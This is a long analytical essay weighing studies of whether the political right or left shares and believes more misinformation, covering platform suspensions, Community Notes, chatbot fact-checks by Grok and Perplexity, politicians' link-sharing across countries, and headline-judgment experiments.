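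The researchers judged the links using trust ratings of 60 news sites by fact-checkers and by a politically balanced panel. The numbers match those in one of the studies by Pennycook and Rand, who also co-wrote this paper. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. Trump-hashtag users also shared far more low-quality links by the ratings of the panel's Republicans alone. The New York Post and the Daily Mail were among the more trusted sites, so the panel wasn't simply marking down everything right of centre.

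Telling hoax sites from national newspapers is still an easy test, but it may be enough for this purpose, since most people who complain about misinformation have hoax sites in mind.

Mosleh and colleagues found the same association in seven further datasets from 2016 to 2023, including the Facebook posts of survey respondents in 2016 and several samples of Twitter users. The datasets include 16 countries, but these all come from a single survey experiment on false claims about COVID-19, which provides little evidence about what people outside the United States post about politics.

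The main sample consists of people who posted a candidate's hashtag, and the researchers warn that they don't represent ordinary liberals and conservatives. The researchers also accept that the pattern might differ at other times. Reason magazine suggests why: Trump's supporters naturally shared claims about a stolen election in 2020, and after 2016 Democrats were surely more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat. The remark about Democrats is a guess. The stolen-election claims can't explain much of the gap in links, because the researchers collected the links before the election, but they could explain a good deal of the gap in suspensions.

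### What unequal sanctions can show

Enforcing a rule equally gives unequal results if one side breaks it more often. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users on each side, and 200 on side A and 50 on side B break a rule. If the platform catches and suspends 80% of the offenders on each side, it will suspend four times as many people from side A (160) as from side B (40) without being biased.

Now suppose that the platform favours side A and catches only half of its offenders, but still catches 80% of side B's. It suspends 100 people and 40 people. Side A can still complain that it has two and a half times as many suspensions, although the platform is protecting it. In general, if V is the share of users who break the rule and E is the share of offenders whom the platform suspends,

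suspension rate of A ÷ suspension rate of B = (V_A ÷ V_B) × (E_A ÷ E_B).

Enforcement is biased when E_A and E_B differ. To work out E_A ÷ E_B from the ratio of suspensions, you also need to know how many people on each side broke the rule.

Mosleh and colleagues' results can't be used in this formula, because sharing a link to a low-quality website was not in itself an offence on Twitter, and the median number of links is not a count of offenders. Dividing the ratio of suspensions (4.4) by the ratio of low-quality links (4) gives 1.1, but that doesn't show that enforcement was almost perfectly fair.

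Twitter also suspended people for other reasons. Mosleh and colleagues estimated that the pro-Trump users were more likely to be bots. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021) covers 355,000 suspended accounts that had posted about the same election. Their owners swore more and used more hashtags attacking people than a comparison group of users Twitter had not suspended. They also shared news from heavily biased right-leaning sites, so it is hard to tell which behavior led to the suspensions.

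The nine months Mosleh and colleagues waited included the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) reports that removals of news posts on Facebook fell fairly evenly across the political spectrum before that date. In an eight-day period around the riot, far-right pages accounted for 50.8% of the engagement with removed posts. These totals don't show whether one side broke the rules more or Facebook enforced them more strictly against that side.

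The evidence undermines an argument that conservatives often make about the platforms, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. Mosleh (2024) writes in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* that the analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias". A better test would compare accounts that did the same things but had different politics, ideally using the platform's own record of why it suspended each one.

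Critics could also accept all of this and object to the rule itself. A ban on false claims of election fraud applies to everybody, but after the 2020 election it would mostly have caught Trump's supporters. Counting suspensions can't show whether choosing that rule was biased. That depends on how much harm the claims did, and on whether the platform would have written a similar rule if the other side had lost and made the same claims.

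### Posts with Community Notes

Outlet ratings also miss posts without links, and most posts have none. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, therefore used Community Notes on X. They examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred the politics of the people whose posts the notes criticised, mainly from the accounts those people followed.

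Republicans had written the post in 60% of cases. X's bridging algorithm then rated 19,569 of the notes as helpful, a rating that requires approval from raters who usually disagree. Of these, 13,658 were on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval about 2.0 to 2.7).

The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two smaller ratios, each about 1.5. Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and a larger share of those notes were rated helpful (10.4%, compared with 6.8% for Democrats). Different objections apply to each of these ratios.

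The number of posts can't explain why Republicans attract more notes. Renault and colleagues took a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", from 2014 to 2024, and found that Democrats had written more of them than Republicans had. This was still true after Elon Musk bought the platform, although the difference had shrunk considerably. However, the researchers sorted the people who wrote these posts by only one of the methods used in the main analysis, and when they used that method alone for the notes, the ratio was 1.7 instead of 2.3. A like-for-like comparison should therefore start from 1.7 and adjust it upwards because Democrats posted more.

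This check counts every post once, however many people saw it. Users are more likely to write notes on widely viewed posts, so Republicans would get more notes if their posts dominated among the most viewed. Angermaier and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. Among well-connected accounts in June 2024, the last month of the notes data, posts that linked to left-leaning outlets still had more views on average than posts that linked to right-leaning ones. Views of the right-leaning posts then rose about 2.5-fold by the end of October. Reach is therefore a less likely explanation for notes written before the summer of 2024, but a more likely one for any later study. This evidence covers only posts that link to rated news outlets, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

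The check also doesn't account for what posts are about. A random sample of posts containing "the" will include many on topics nobody fact-checks, such as football and recipes. Suppose each side writes 1,000 posts, 200 of one side's posts and 100 of the other's make political claims, and 5% of the political claims on each side are misleading. The first side will have ten misleading posts and the second will have five. The first side puts out more misinformation, but a typical political claim is equally reliable on both sides, and reliability is what an editor choosing between two claims would want to know.

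Renault and colleagues break the helpful notes down by topic. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts about health, 73.3% of those about politics, 68.8% about science, 63.7% about the economy and 66.9% about everything else. So the gap isn't confined to politics. But to turn these shares into rates, we would need to know what share of all posts on each topic Republicans wrote, and the sample in the base-rate check isn't divided by topic.

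The gap in how often notes succeed doesn't have this problem, because it compares only posts that somebody has already challenged. It remained when the researchers adjusted for topic and for the author's follower count, verified status and number of posts. After these adjustments, the odds that a note was rated helpful were 63% higher if the post was by a Republican. People may write flimsy notes about famous Democrats, which would widen the gap. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts were rated helpful, but leaving him out barely changes the success rate for notes on Democrats' posts, from 6.78% to about 6.84%. If people often wrote weak notes about Democrats in general, that would affect the gap more.

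Renault and colleagues' other check concerns who takes part in Community Notes. People tend to challenge the other side's posts, so a surplus of Democrats among the contributors would produce more notes on Republicans' posts. The researchers reply that the bridging algorithm should shrink such an imbalance, whereas the share of notes that were on Republicans' posts grew from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones. This is a good reply to the worry about numbers, but it doesn't address differences in how the two sides rate notes. Truong and colleagues' simulations showed that a hostile minority of raters can keep a note hidden. If Democrats on X voted down notes on their own side's posts more readily than Republicans did, fewer of those notes would get through, but we can't tell from the totals whether this happened.

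The study is strong evidence that Republicans on X posted more material that a mixed group of users considered misleading, but weaker evidence about how much less reliable the average Republican post about politics was.

### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

X users can also ask a chatbot whether a post is true. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, an AI search tool, both reply in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 of these requests in English from February to September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

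People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Grok did so even though Musk has accused fact-checkers of bias against Republicans.

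But neither bot is a very reliable judge. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. *@Grok Is This True?* also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. According to its abstract, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that programmers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

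Random mistakes by the bots would tend to hide a difference between the parties, so poor agreement alone is no reason to dismiss the result. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If both bots learned from similar text or looked up the same fact-checks before answering, their answers are not independent and may partly repeat the judgments of the human fact-checkers whom critics distrust. The sample also contains only posts that someone thought worth checking. These bots date from 2025, and current models may be considerably better.

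DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war, in which Grok was inconsistent and had trouble recognising AI-generated images and video. Even so, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When people knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines.

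The chatbots may also be making Community Notes a worse source of data. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the number of contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch on X. By January 2026, automated writers were producing about 18% of the notes rated helpful. A repeat of the 2025 study would therefore measure ordinary users' judgment less directly.

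### Scores of left- and right-leaning outlets

The most recent figures on outlets come from October 2026. Angermaier and colleagues collected about 27 million tweets from a random sample of users and 31 million from accounts those users had retweeted, which were much better connected. They looked up the NewsGuard score of every rated outlet the tweets linked to. Among the random users, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets went to outlets scoring between 80 and 100. For right-leaning outlets, the range was 30 to 69.5. Among the well-connected accounts, the ranges were 87.5 to 100 for left-leaning outlets and 20 to 69.5 for right-leaning ones.

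At least three quarters of the links to left-leaning outlets went to ones that pass NewsGuard's threshold of 60, while at least a quarter of the links to right-leaning outlets went to ones that score 30 or less. But at least a quarter of the right-leaning links went to outlets that pass. Someone who wants decent conservative sources can find them, though they will have to reject many more poor ones than someone looking for liberal sources.

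Being well connected made almost no difference to the quality of what people shared. Angermaier and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from the supply of news, not from the users who share it. I expect supply to matter, but their data can't separate its effect from that of the users.

The links in these tweets show which outlets people shared, so the scores would look the same if the right had dozens of careful outlets that few people linked to. A study of supply would have to count what outlets publish, whether or not anyone shares it. NewsGuard supplied both the scores and the labels for political lean, so a mistake about which outlets count as right-leaning would affect the comparison.

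### Politicians in the United States and elsewhere

Politicians are easier to study than the public because their parties are known and complete lists of them exist. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing by political elites*, collected the tweets of members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments from January 2016 to March 2022. They calculated what share of the links to outlets rated by NewsGuard went to outlets scoring below 60.

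| Country | Main party of the right | Main party of the left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans 3.87% | Democrats 0.42% | 9.1 |
| Germany | CDU/CSU 0.19% | SPD 0.03% | 6.1 |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives 0.23% | Labour 0.05% | 4.7 |

The three countries differ more in their percentages than in their ratios. German and British conservatives shared such links about half as often as American Democrats, and the ratios for those countries come from very small numbers of links. The trends also differ. The Republican share rose from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed at 0.4%. Lasser and colleagues repeated the American analysis with a separate list of unreliable sites and found that the Republican share rose from 5.8% to 11.3%.

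They call this "a uniquely American dilemma", which is true only of the large parties. The share for the AfD, Germany's far-right party, was 8.8% in the earlier period and 6.8% in the later one, higher than the Republicans' share both times. The German figures are less certain than the American ones because NewsGuard had rated only 145 German-language sites, against 6,860 in English, and could easily have missed small German sites with poor standards.

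In another paper, *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) studied the wording of tweets by members of Congress. They distinguished language about sincere belief from language about evidence, and found that both kinds had become more common in both parties. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief language was associated with a 12.8-point drop in the NewsGuard score of the linked outlet, but there was no such drop among Democrats. This correlation doesn't show that expressing sincere belief makes anyone choose worse sources.

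In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand scored users by the fact-checking records of the public figures they followed. Conservatives tended to follow figures who had made more false statements, and people who followed such figures shared news from lower-quality outlets, even after the researchers adjusted for ideology.

*When Do Parties Lie?* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) makes the widest comparison between countries. It uses 32 million tweets that 8,198 members of parliament in 26 countries posted from 2017 to 2022. Törnberg and Chueri took factuality ratings for 582,148 of the links in these tweets from Media Bias/Fact Check and a Wikipedia list of fake news sites. They converted each rating to a number from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high) and averaged the numbers for each of 177 parties. As a check, a coder read 250 of the linked articles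 without knowing the outlets' ratings and found that most of those from low-rated outlets were misleading.

They then asked which kinds of party have low averages. Leaving out the control variables, their model has the form

predicted factuality = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R),

where P is how populist a party is, from 0 to 1, and R is how far right it is. A step to the right changes the prediction by β₂ + β₃P, so the effect of being right-wing can depend on how populist the party is. Törnberg and Chueri found no significant β₂, but a significant β₃. Among parties that weren't populist, left and right shared sources of similar quality. Among populist parties, the further right a party stood, the worse its sources were. In a separate analysis by type of party, the radical right had the lowest factuality, although conservative parties were not significantly different from it.

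If this is right, the claim that the right has worse information is too broad. A Christian Democrat and a left-wing socialist may use equally good sources, and one family of parties accounts for the difference. But R measures only economic policy, so a party that combines generous welfare with hostility to immigration would not score as very right-wing, even if most voters would call it that. The result therefore doesn't show that cultural conservatism makes no difference. The lack of a significant effect among 177 parties also doesn't prove that there is none.

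### Misinformation on the left

The left shares misinformation too, and in some studies its strongest partisans share a good deal. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, examined 15,056 Twitter accounts from June 2017. They measured how partisan each user's news sources were and the fraction of the user's links that went to low-quality sites. The two measures correlated about equally on both sides, at 0.69 among right-leaning users and 0.64 among left-leaning users. When the researchers adjusted for how closed each user's circle was, the gap widened, with a coefficient for partisanship of 0.651 on the right and 0.435 on the left.

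The sample includes only people who shared at least one low-quality link, which removed 30% of the active left-leaning users but only 5% of the right-leaning ones. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the left's most careful users and makes the two sides look more alike than they were. The list of low-quality sites also has a category for "extreme bias", which accounts for about 40% of the labels on the links. People who share very partisan news will almost by definition share more links in that category, so some of the correlation on both sides comes from how the list was drawn up.

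Nikolov and colleagues conclude that platforms which try to be "balanced" in their action against misinformation are relying on a false equivalence and are therefore biased. That follows if balance means equal numbers of sanctions, but not if it means applying one rule to everybody.

In *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022) found a similarly mixed pattern in tweets about COVID-19 from the first half of 2020. Conservatives saw and shared more misinformation overall, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and the most extreme liberals also shared more of it than moderate ones did. The researchers then subtracted the factuality of what each person saw from the factuality of what they shared. By this measure, hardline liberals amplified misinformation more than hardline conservatives did.

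That result can be consistent with the usual finding, because it depends on the quality of the news each group sees. Suppose a liberal sees news with an average factuality of 0.8 and shares news averaging 0.6, while a conservative sees 0.5 and shares 0.4. The liberal has lowered the quality by more but still shares the better news. Rao and colleagues also found that political moderates tended to share material that was more factual than what they saw. None of these studies found that the centre shared the most misinformation.

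A few other findings point to low-quality information on the left. Lasser and colleagues found that German parties at both extremes shared more untrustworthy links than the parties in between. In *Author Correction*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) withdrew their abstract's statement that more extreme ideology went with more exposure to misinformation among conservatives but not liberals. In the body of the paper, they report only that the association was stronger among conservatives.

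All of these records come from Twitter, X or Facebook. Many left-leaning users have since moved from X to Bluesky, and none of the studies covers what they post there. If the most committed partisans on the left were among those who moved, data from X alone would now understate the left's share of misinformation. Törnberg and Chueri can't extend their data to cover politicians' behavior since 2022, because X ended the researcher access they had used.

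## Surveys and experiments on who believes false claims

What people share is an unreliable guide to what they believe, so researchers comparing beliefs have to ask people directly. In the usual study, participants read a mix of true and false headlines or short claims and rate how accurate each one is. Almost all of these studies come from the United States.

### Telling true from false, and being ready to say "true"

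A person may believe a lot of false claims for two quite different reasons. They may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, or they may just believe most of what they read. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, which uses the share of true claims that a person calls true (H) and the share of false claims that the person calls true (F):

discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

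The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Someone who guesses has a discernment of 0. The value of c is negative for someone who tends to say "true" and positive for someone who tends to say "false".

Suppose three people each judge 50 true and 50 false claims:

| | True claims called true | False claims called true | Discernment | Response bias |
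|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 46 | 20 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Cal | 30 | 20 | 0.51 | 0 |

Ben tells true claims from false ones about as well as Ana does, but he says "true" more often. Cal does not do much better than chance. Ben and Cal believe the same number of false claims, so a survey with only false claims would make them look equally gullible.

Partisan bias, the tendency to accept a claim because it suits one's own side, also helps explain who believes misinformation. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured it separately from people's general readiness to say "true" in two studies, one on political misinformation and one on COVID-19 vaccines. Both tendencies explained a considerable part of the differences in how much misinformation people believed. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related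 misinformation* (2026) cites research in which people's leniency towards anti-vaccine claims, compared with pro-vaccine ones, predicted their susceptibility better than their discernment did.

### Beliefs about viral news in 2019

Earlier polls often asked about falsehoods that prominent Republicans had promoted, such as doubts about where Barack Obama was born, and conservatives were bound to do badly on those. Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, wanted their choice of claims to depend less on researchers' ideas of what to ask. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they retrieved the 5,000 news stories with the most reactions, shares and comments on Facebook and Twitter. From these they picked 20 viral political stories, ten with clearly true key claims and ten with clearly false ones, and wrote a short statement of each claim.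 They judged truth using the outlet, other coverage, fact-checks and experts.

The polling company YouGov put the 240 statements to a representative panel of Americans over 12 rounds. The panel started with 1,204 people, and between 801 and 908 of them answered each later round. Garrett and Bond scored discernment as roughly the chance that a person rates a random true statement as more believable than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

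Conservatives had lower scores and were more inclined to call any claim true. Strong conservatives' estimated score was closer to the score expected from guessing than to that of strong liberals. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) reports that 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats called "definitely true" a false claim that Hillary Clinton had colluded with Russia to sell it 20% of the US uranium supply in return for donations. A true statement about overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities was called "definitely true" by 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans.

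Garrett and Bond also asked a separate group of Democrats and Republicans which party each statement would help if it were true. Among the true statements, 65.0% helped the left and 10.0% the right. Among the false ones, 45.8% helped the right and 23.3% the left. With that mix, a liberal who believed whatever helped their own side would judge many more statements correctly than a conservative who did the same.

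Garrett and Bond attribute the gap "in large part" to this mix, without giving a percentage. Their estimates allow a rough calculation. When the share of true claims that help a person's side rises from 10% to 90%, the predicted score rises from 0.63 to 0.77. When the share of false claims that help it rises by the same amount, the score falls from 0.71 to 0.60. At those rates, the average mix of claims would put a Democrat about 0.13 ahead of an otherwise similar Republican, which is a lot on a scale that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. (This leaves out the effects of claims that harm a person's side.)

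Conservatives still did slightly worse after Garrett and Bond adjusted for the mix of claims, according to Ohio State University. A weakness of the adjustment is that true claims favoured the left in every round, so the researchers never saw how conservatives do when most true claims favour the right. They had to estimate this from smaller changes between rounds and from differences between people.

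Liberals' discernment also fell as the share of false claims that helped their side rose. It fell faster than conservatives' and was about as low in the most extreme cases. When most of the true stories were politically neutral, the two groups did equally well.

Garrett and Bond think the gap would narrow if fewer false claims favoured conservatives, or if more accurate claims did. They see a risk in each remedy. Platforms trying to reduce false claims may suppress conservative ones unfairly, and news outlets trying to add accurate claims may promote trivial stories so that both sides have something. An editor who looks for good sources to fill one side's half of a summary faces the second risk, because a well-sourced point may be unimportant.

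### Thirty-one experiments with headlines

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 people from 31 American experiments. The analysis left out independents, and about 58% of the participants were Democrats and 42% Republicans. People judged 67.9% of the headlines correctly.

Republicans' discernment was 0.42 lower than Democrats' (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.51), a gap about a third the size of the overall average of 1.19. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true. Members of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, and Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference in the size of this partisan bias. Two groups can therefore be equally biased but differ in accuracy, and much of the argument over whether conservatives are "more biased"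 confuses bias with accuracy.

Showing the source with a headline helped people tell true news from false, and it helped Republicans more than Democrats. The size of the party gap may therefore depend partly on whether participants can see the source.

Pooling the experiments makes the estimate more precise but can't remove a flaw they share. Researchers mostly took false headlines from fact-checking organisations and true ones from mainstream outlets, and they usually showed equal numbers of each, unlike an ordinary news feed. If fact-checkers tend to choose one side's most tempting falsehoods, every study that uses their selections will be skewed in the same way.

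### How the choice of claims changes the result

Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally biased, and each believes 60% of the false claims that suit their side and 20% of those that suit the other. A researcher asks about ten false claims. If seven suit conservatives and three suit liberals, the average conservative will believe 4.8 of them and the average liberal 3.2. If three suit conservatives and seven suit liberals, the average liberal will look more gullible by the same margin. With five claims of each kind, both will believe four.

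The choice of headlines can change a study's result even when the list is carefully balanced. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which Clinton supporters had shown better discernment than Trump supporters. The experiment's 24 headlines were balanced both between true and false and between the parties. Clemm von Hohenberg drew 16 of them at random 500 times, keeping the balance, and Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of these smaller sets. With another equally reasonable selection, the original researchers could easily have reported that the parties were equal.

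For one study, Clemm von Hohenberg sampled headlines instead of handpicking them. Half of the 80 items came from 775,282 articles on Google News and half from 710 items that three fact-checking sites had rated completely true or completely false. Each of 1,393 Americans rated the accuracy of eight items from 0 to 6. In the fitted model, extremely liberal people rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, while extremely conservative people rated them 0.60 points higher. But liberals showed more partisan bias, and the most conservative people showed no detectable bias.

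The false items in the sample tended to suit conservatives. When Clemm von Hohenberg analyzed subsets balanced between the sides, both differences tended to disappear. But the subsets contain fewer answers, which makes a difference harder to detect, and Sultan and colleagues still found a party gap after accounting for whether each headline suited the participant. The choice of claims can therefore explain a good deal, though probably not everything.

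Researchers can use a balanced list to test whether the two sides are equally good at judging equally tempting claims. A random sample of the news in circulation is better for measuring whose beliefs about that news are more accurate. The sample matters more for judging whether neutrality lets in worse information, because editors and AI assistants have to work with what people publish.

### Identical claims about each party

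Ryan and Aziz (2020), in *Is the Political Right More Credulous?*, invented two rumours instead of using real news. In one, state legislators in Ohio had accepted laundered money from Canadian steel manufacturers. In the other, a prosecutor in Wisconsin had plotted with party colleagues to suppress evidence of a wealthy donor's sexual crimes. For each participant, they randomly chose which rumour was about Republicans and which was about Democrats. Participants could not have heard either rumour before, and neither was inherently more plausible for one party.

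The experiment used a representative American sample, with 2,060 interviews completed in the spring of 2018. People in both parties found a rumour more likely when it was about their opponents, by almost exactly the same amount. The average effect was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the parties of 0.05 or more. It therefore rules out a big difference in partisan bias but could have missed one of 0.02 or 0.03.

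A replication in July 2019 with 2,006 participants makes it look even less likely that only the right is biased. The *Supporting Information for Is the Political Right More Credulous?* (2020) reports that belief in a rumour rose by 0.098 among Democrats and 0.047 among Republicans when the rumour was about the other party. Most of the difference came from the Wisconsin rumour. Ryan and Aziz also tested stories about incompetence, hypocrisy and rudeness, and found no sign that Republicans were more easily swayed on any of these topics.

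The researchers considered whether Democrats were more credulous in 2019 because their party had lost the presidency, but noted that Democrats had even less power in 2018, when Republicans also held both houses of Congress. They cautioned that their experiments don't imply that false beliefs are equally common on both sides. The experiments also can't measure discernment, because they included no matching true political rumours.

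Research on conspiracy theories has found a similar pattern. In eight national surveys between 2016 and 2021, researchers asked Americans whether they believed 52 conspiracy theories. Republicans were more likely to believe theories that accused Democrats or that conservative leaders had endorsed, and Democrats were more likely to believe theories that accused Republicans or the rich. Party made no difference to belief in many others, such as those about fluoride or the Kennedy assassination. The researchers then wrote five theories in two versions that differed only in which party they accused, and tested them on 2,041 people in 2017 and 3,994 in 2020. Republicans and Democrats were equally partisan in five of the ten comparisons, and Democrats were more partisan in the other five.

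The researchers also found little connection between ideology and a general tendency to see conspiracies. Across 18 surveys from 2012 to 2021, with 31,741 participants, the average correlation between that tendency and conservatism was 0.04. But no list of 52 theories is representative, and a person could distrust conspiracy theories and still believe a lot of ordinary false news. These surveys are good evidence against the idea that conservatives are especially prone to see conspiracies, but weaker evidence about misinformation in general.

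### The dispute over equal bias

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with over 18,000 American participants, in which people evaluated nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. In a classic example, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies whose results suggested either that it deters crime or that it doesn't. Both groups rated the same methods more highly when they liked the results. Across all 51 experiments, the correlation measuring this bias was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

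In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) rejected this conclusion. They argued that most of the experiments were designed for other purposes, on topics where both sides could be expected to show bias, so the results don't represent political disagreement in general. They added that it can be rational to judge new information by what one already believes, and they accused the field of creating a false equivalence between liberals and conservatives.

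In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration, taxes and global warming, and that liberal researchers could just as well have chosen topics that hid liberal bias. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of political issues. I think Baron and Jost are right that experiments which give both sides an equal stake can't measure who makes more errors about the news in circulation. But they are a fair test of whether the two sides react differently to the same temptation, which is what Ditto and colleagues set out to learn.

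The objection about rationality relies on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Ditto and colleagues accept that the odds a person gives a belief before seeing the evidence should affect the odds they give it afterward. They object to using a prior belief to judge the quality of the evidence, and they included only experiments in which people judged the information itself.

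This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks a new study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study would be right 90% of the time, and a worthless one half the time. The reader should then raise the chance that the study is sound from 50% to about 60% if it finds deterrence, and lower it to about 34% if it finds none. So people can reasonably rate the same study differently when they are unsure how good its methods are.

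But an opponent who is 80% sure of the reverse should make the same adjustments in the opposite direction. Baron and Jost's objection is a reason to doubt that all of the measured effect is bias, but not a reason to think that conservatives are more biased, unless one side's prior beliefs were stronger.

### Possible explanations

Some psychologists think that conservatives process information differently from liberals. The best recent test is *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), which researchers who disagreed designed together. Its two studies, with 6,181 Americans in total, measured how far people revised their beliefs in line with evidence. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals, but the association was weak, with a coefficient of about 0.05. A difference that small could explain part of the gap left over in Garrett and Bond's work, but hardly all of it.

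Fessler (2017) proposed that conservatives may be especially ready to believe warnings, because people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits, and conservatives respond more strongly to negative things. The findings in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* fit this idea better than the rival theory that people see dark forces at work when their party is out of power. But credulity about hazards accounted for only a small part of the variation in people's politics.

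Another possibility is that the two sides have the same motives but see different news. Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) linked people's hostility towards political opponents to the news they shared on Twitter. If both sides want stories that make their opponents look bad, and more of the false stories attack Democrats, Republicans will believe and share more of them without being more gullible. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the same motives affecting what people believe. Liberals and conservatives both rated misinformation from their own side's sources as more accurate, and Americans more readily believed false stories that criticised the other party.

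Supply and demand are hard to separate, because people who make false stories for money watch what sells. Clemm von Hohenberg mentions the teenagers in Macedonia who settled on writing for Trump supporters in 2016 because stories for supporters of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic nomination, worked less well. Garrett and Bond acknowledge that conservative outlets may be serving a credulous audience, in which case differences in supply would partly reflect differences between readers.

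News supply does not seem to account for every false belief either. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined surveys with records of online behaviour and found that most Trump supporters encountered little content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Yet the myth of widespread fraud persisted. People may have picked it up from television, friends or Trump directly.

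That makes cues from leaders a plausible explanation. In the surveys described above, Republicans averaged 3.13 on the 1-to-5 scale of conspiracy thinking in 2012 and 3.51 in October 2016, when Trump was campaigning with conspiracy theories. By October 2018 their average had fallen to 3.17. Democrats' average hardly changed. A fixed psychological trait wouldn't rise and fall like that within six years, although different samples might account for some of the change.

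Evidence from other countries also suggests that belief in false claims depends more on politics than on any universal right-wing trait. The belief that global warming is a hoax is associated with the right in the United States, but it was more common on the left in Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* found that right-wing views went with more belief in false claims in Ireland, Mexico and Spain, but found no significant link in Britain or the United States. These results were adjusted for other characteristics, such as age and education, so the raw differences between the sides may have been larger.

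The last explanation is strategic. Perhaps a side that is losing the contest for public opinion has more reason to spread falsehoods. Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2025), in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, built a mathematical model of such a contest. Two players each control a group of like-minded news sources, and one player's gain in influence is the other's loss. In each period a source chooses between a factual story (a = 1) and a false one (a = 0). False stories attract extra attention but damage the source's credibility c, which changes according to

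next period's c = λc + (1 − λ)a,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how well the public remembers. If λ is 0.9, a fully trusted source falls from 1 to 0.9 after one false story, and a true story brings it back only to 0.91. The players usually but not always pick the better option, to allow for human error.

In the model's equilibrium, very partisan sources spread more misinformation than centrist ones, and when one player spreads more of it, the other does too. This explains why the extremes would differ from the centre, but not why left and right would differ from each other. All sources start fully trusted. Choosing a false story over a true one always lowers next period's credibility by the same amount, 1 − λ, so the credibility rule alone doesn't give an already distrusted source more reason to lie. The weaker-side explanation would require adding a difference between the players, such as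 how sceptical their audiences are.

The predicted arms race is also a poor fit for the behavior of American politicians, since only Republicans linked to low-rated outlets more often over time.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If psychology is the main cause, conservatives should do worse even on invented claims that nobody has heard before, provided the test includes true claims as well as false ones. To test this, researchers could extend Ryan and Aziz's design so that half of the claims describe real but obscure events, matched to the false claims by topic and by which party they help.

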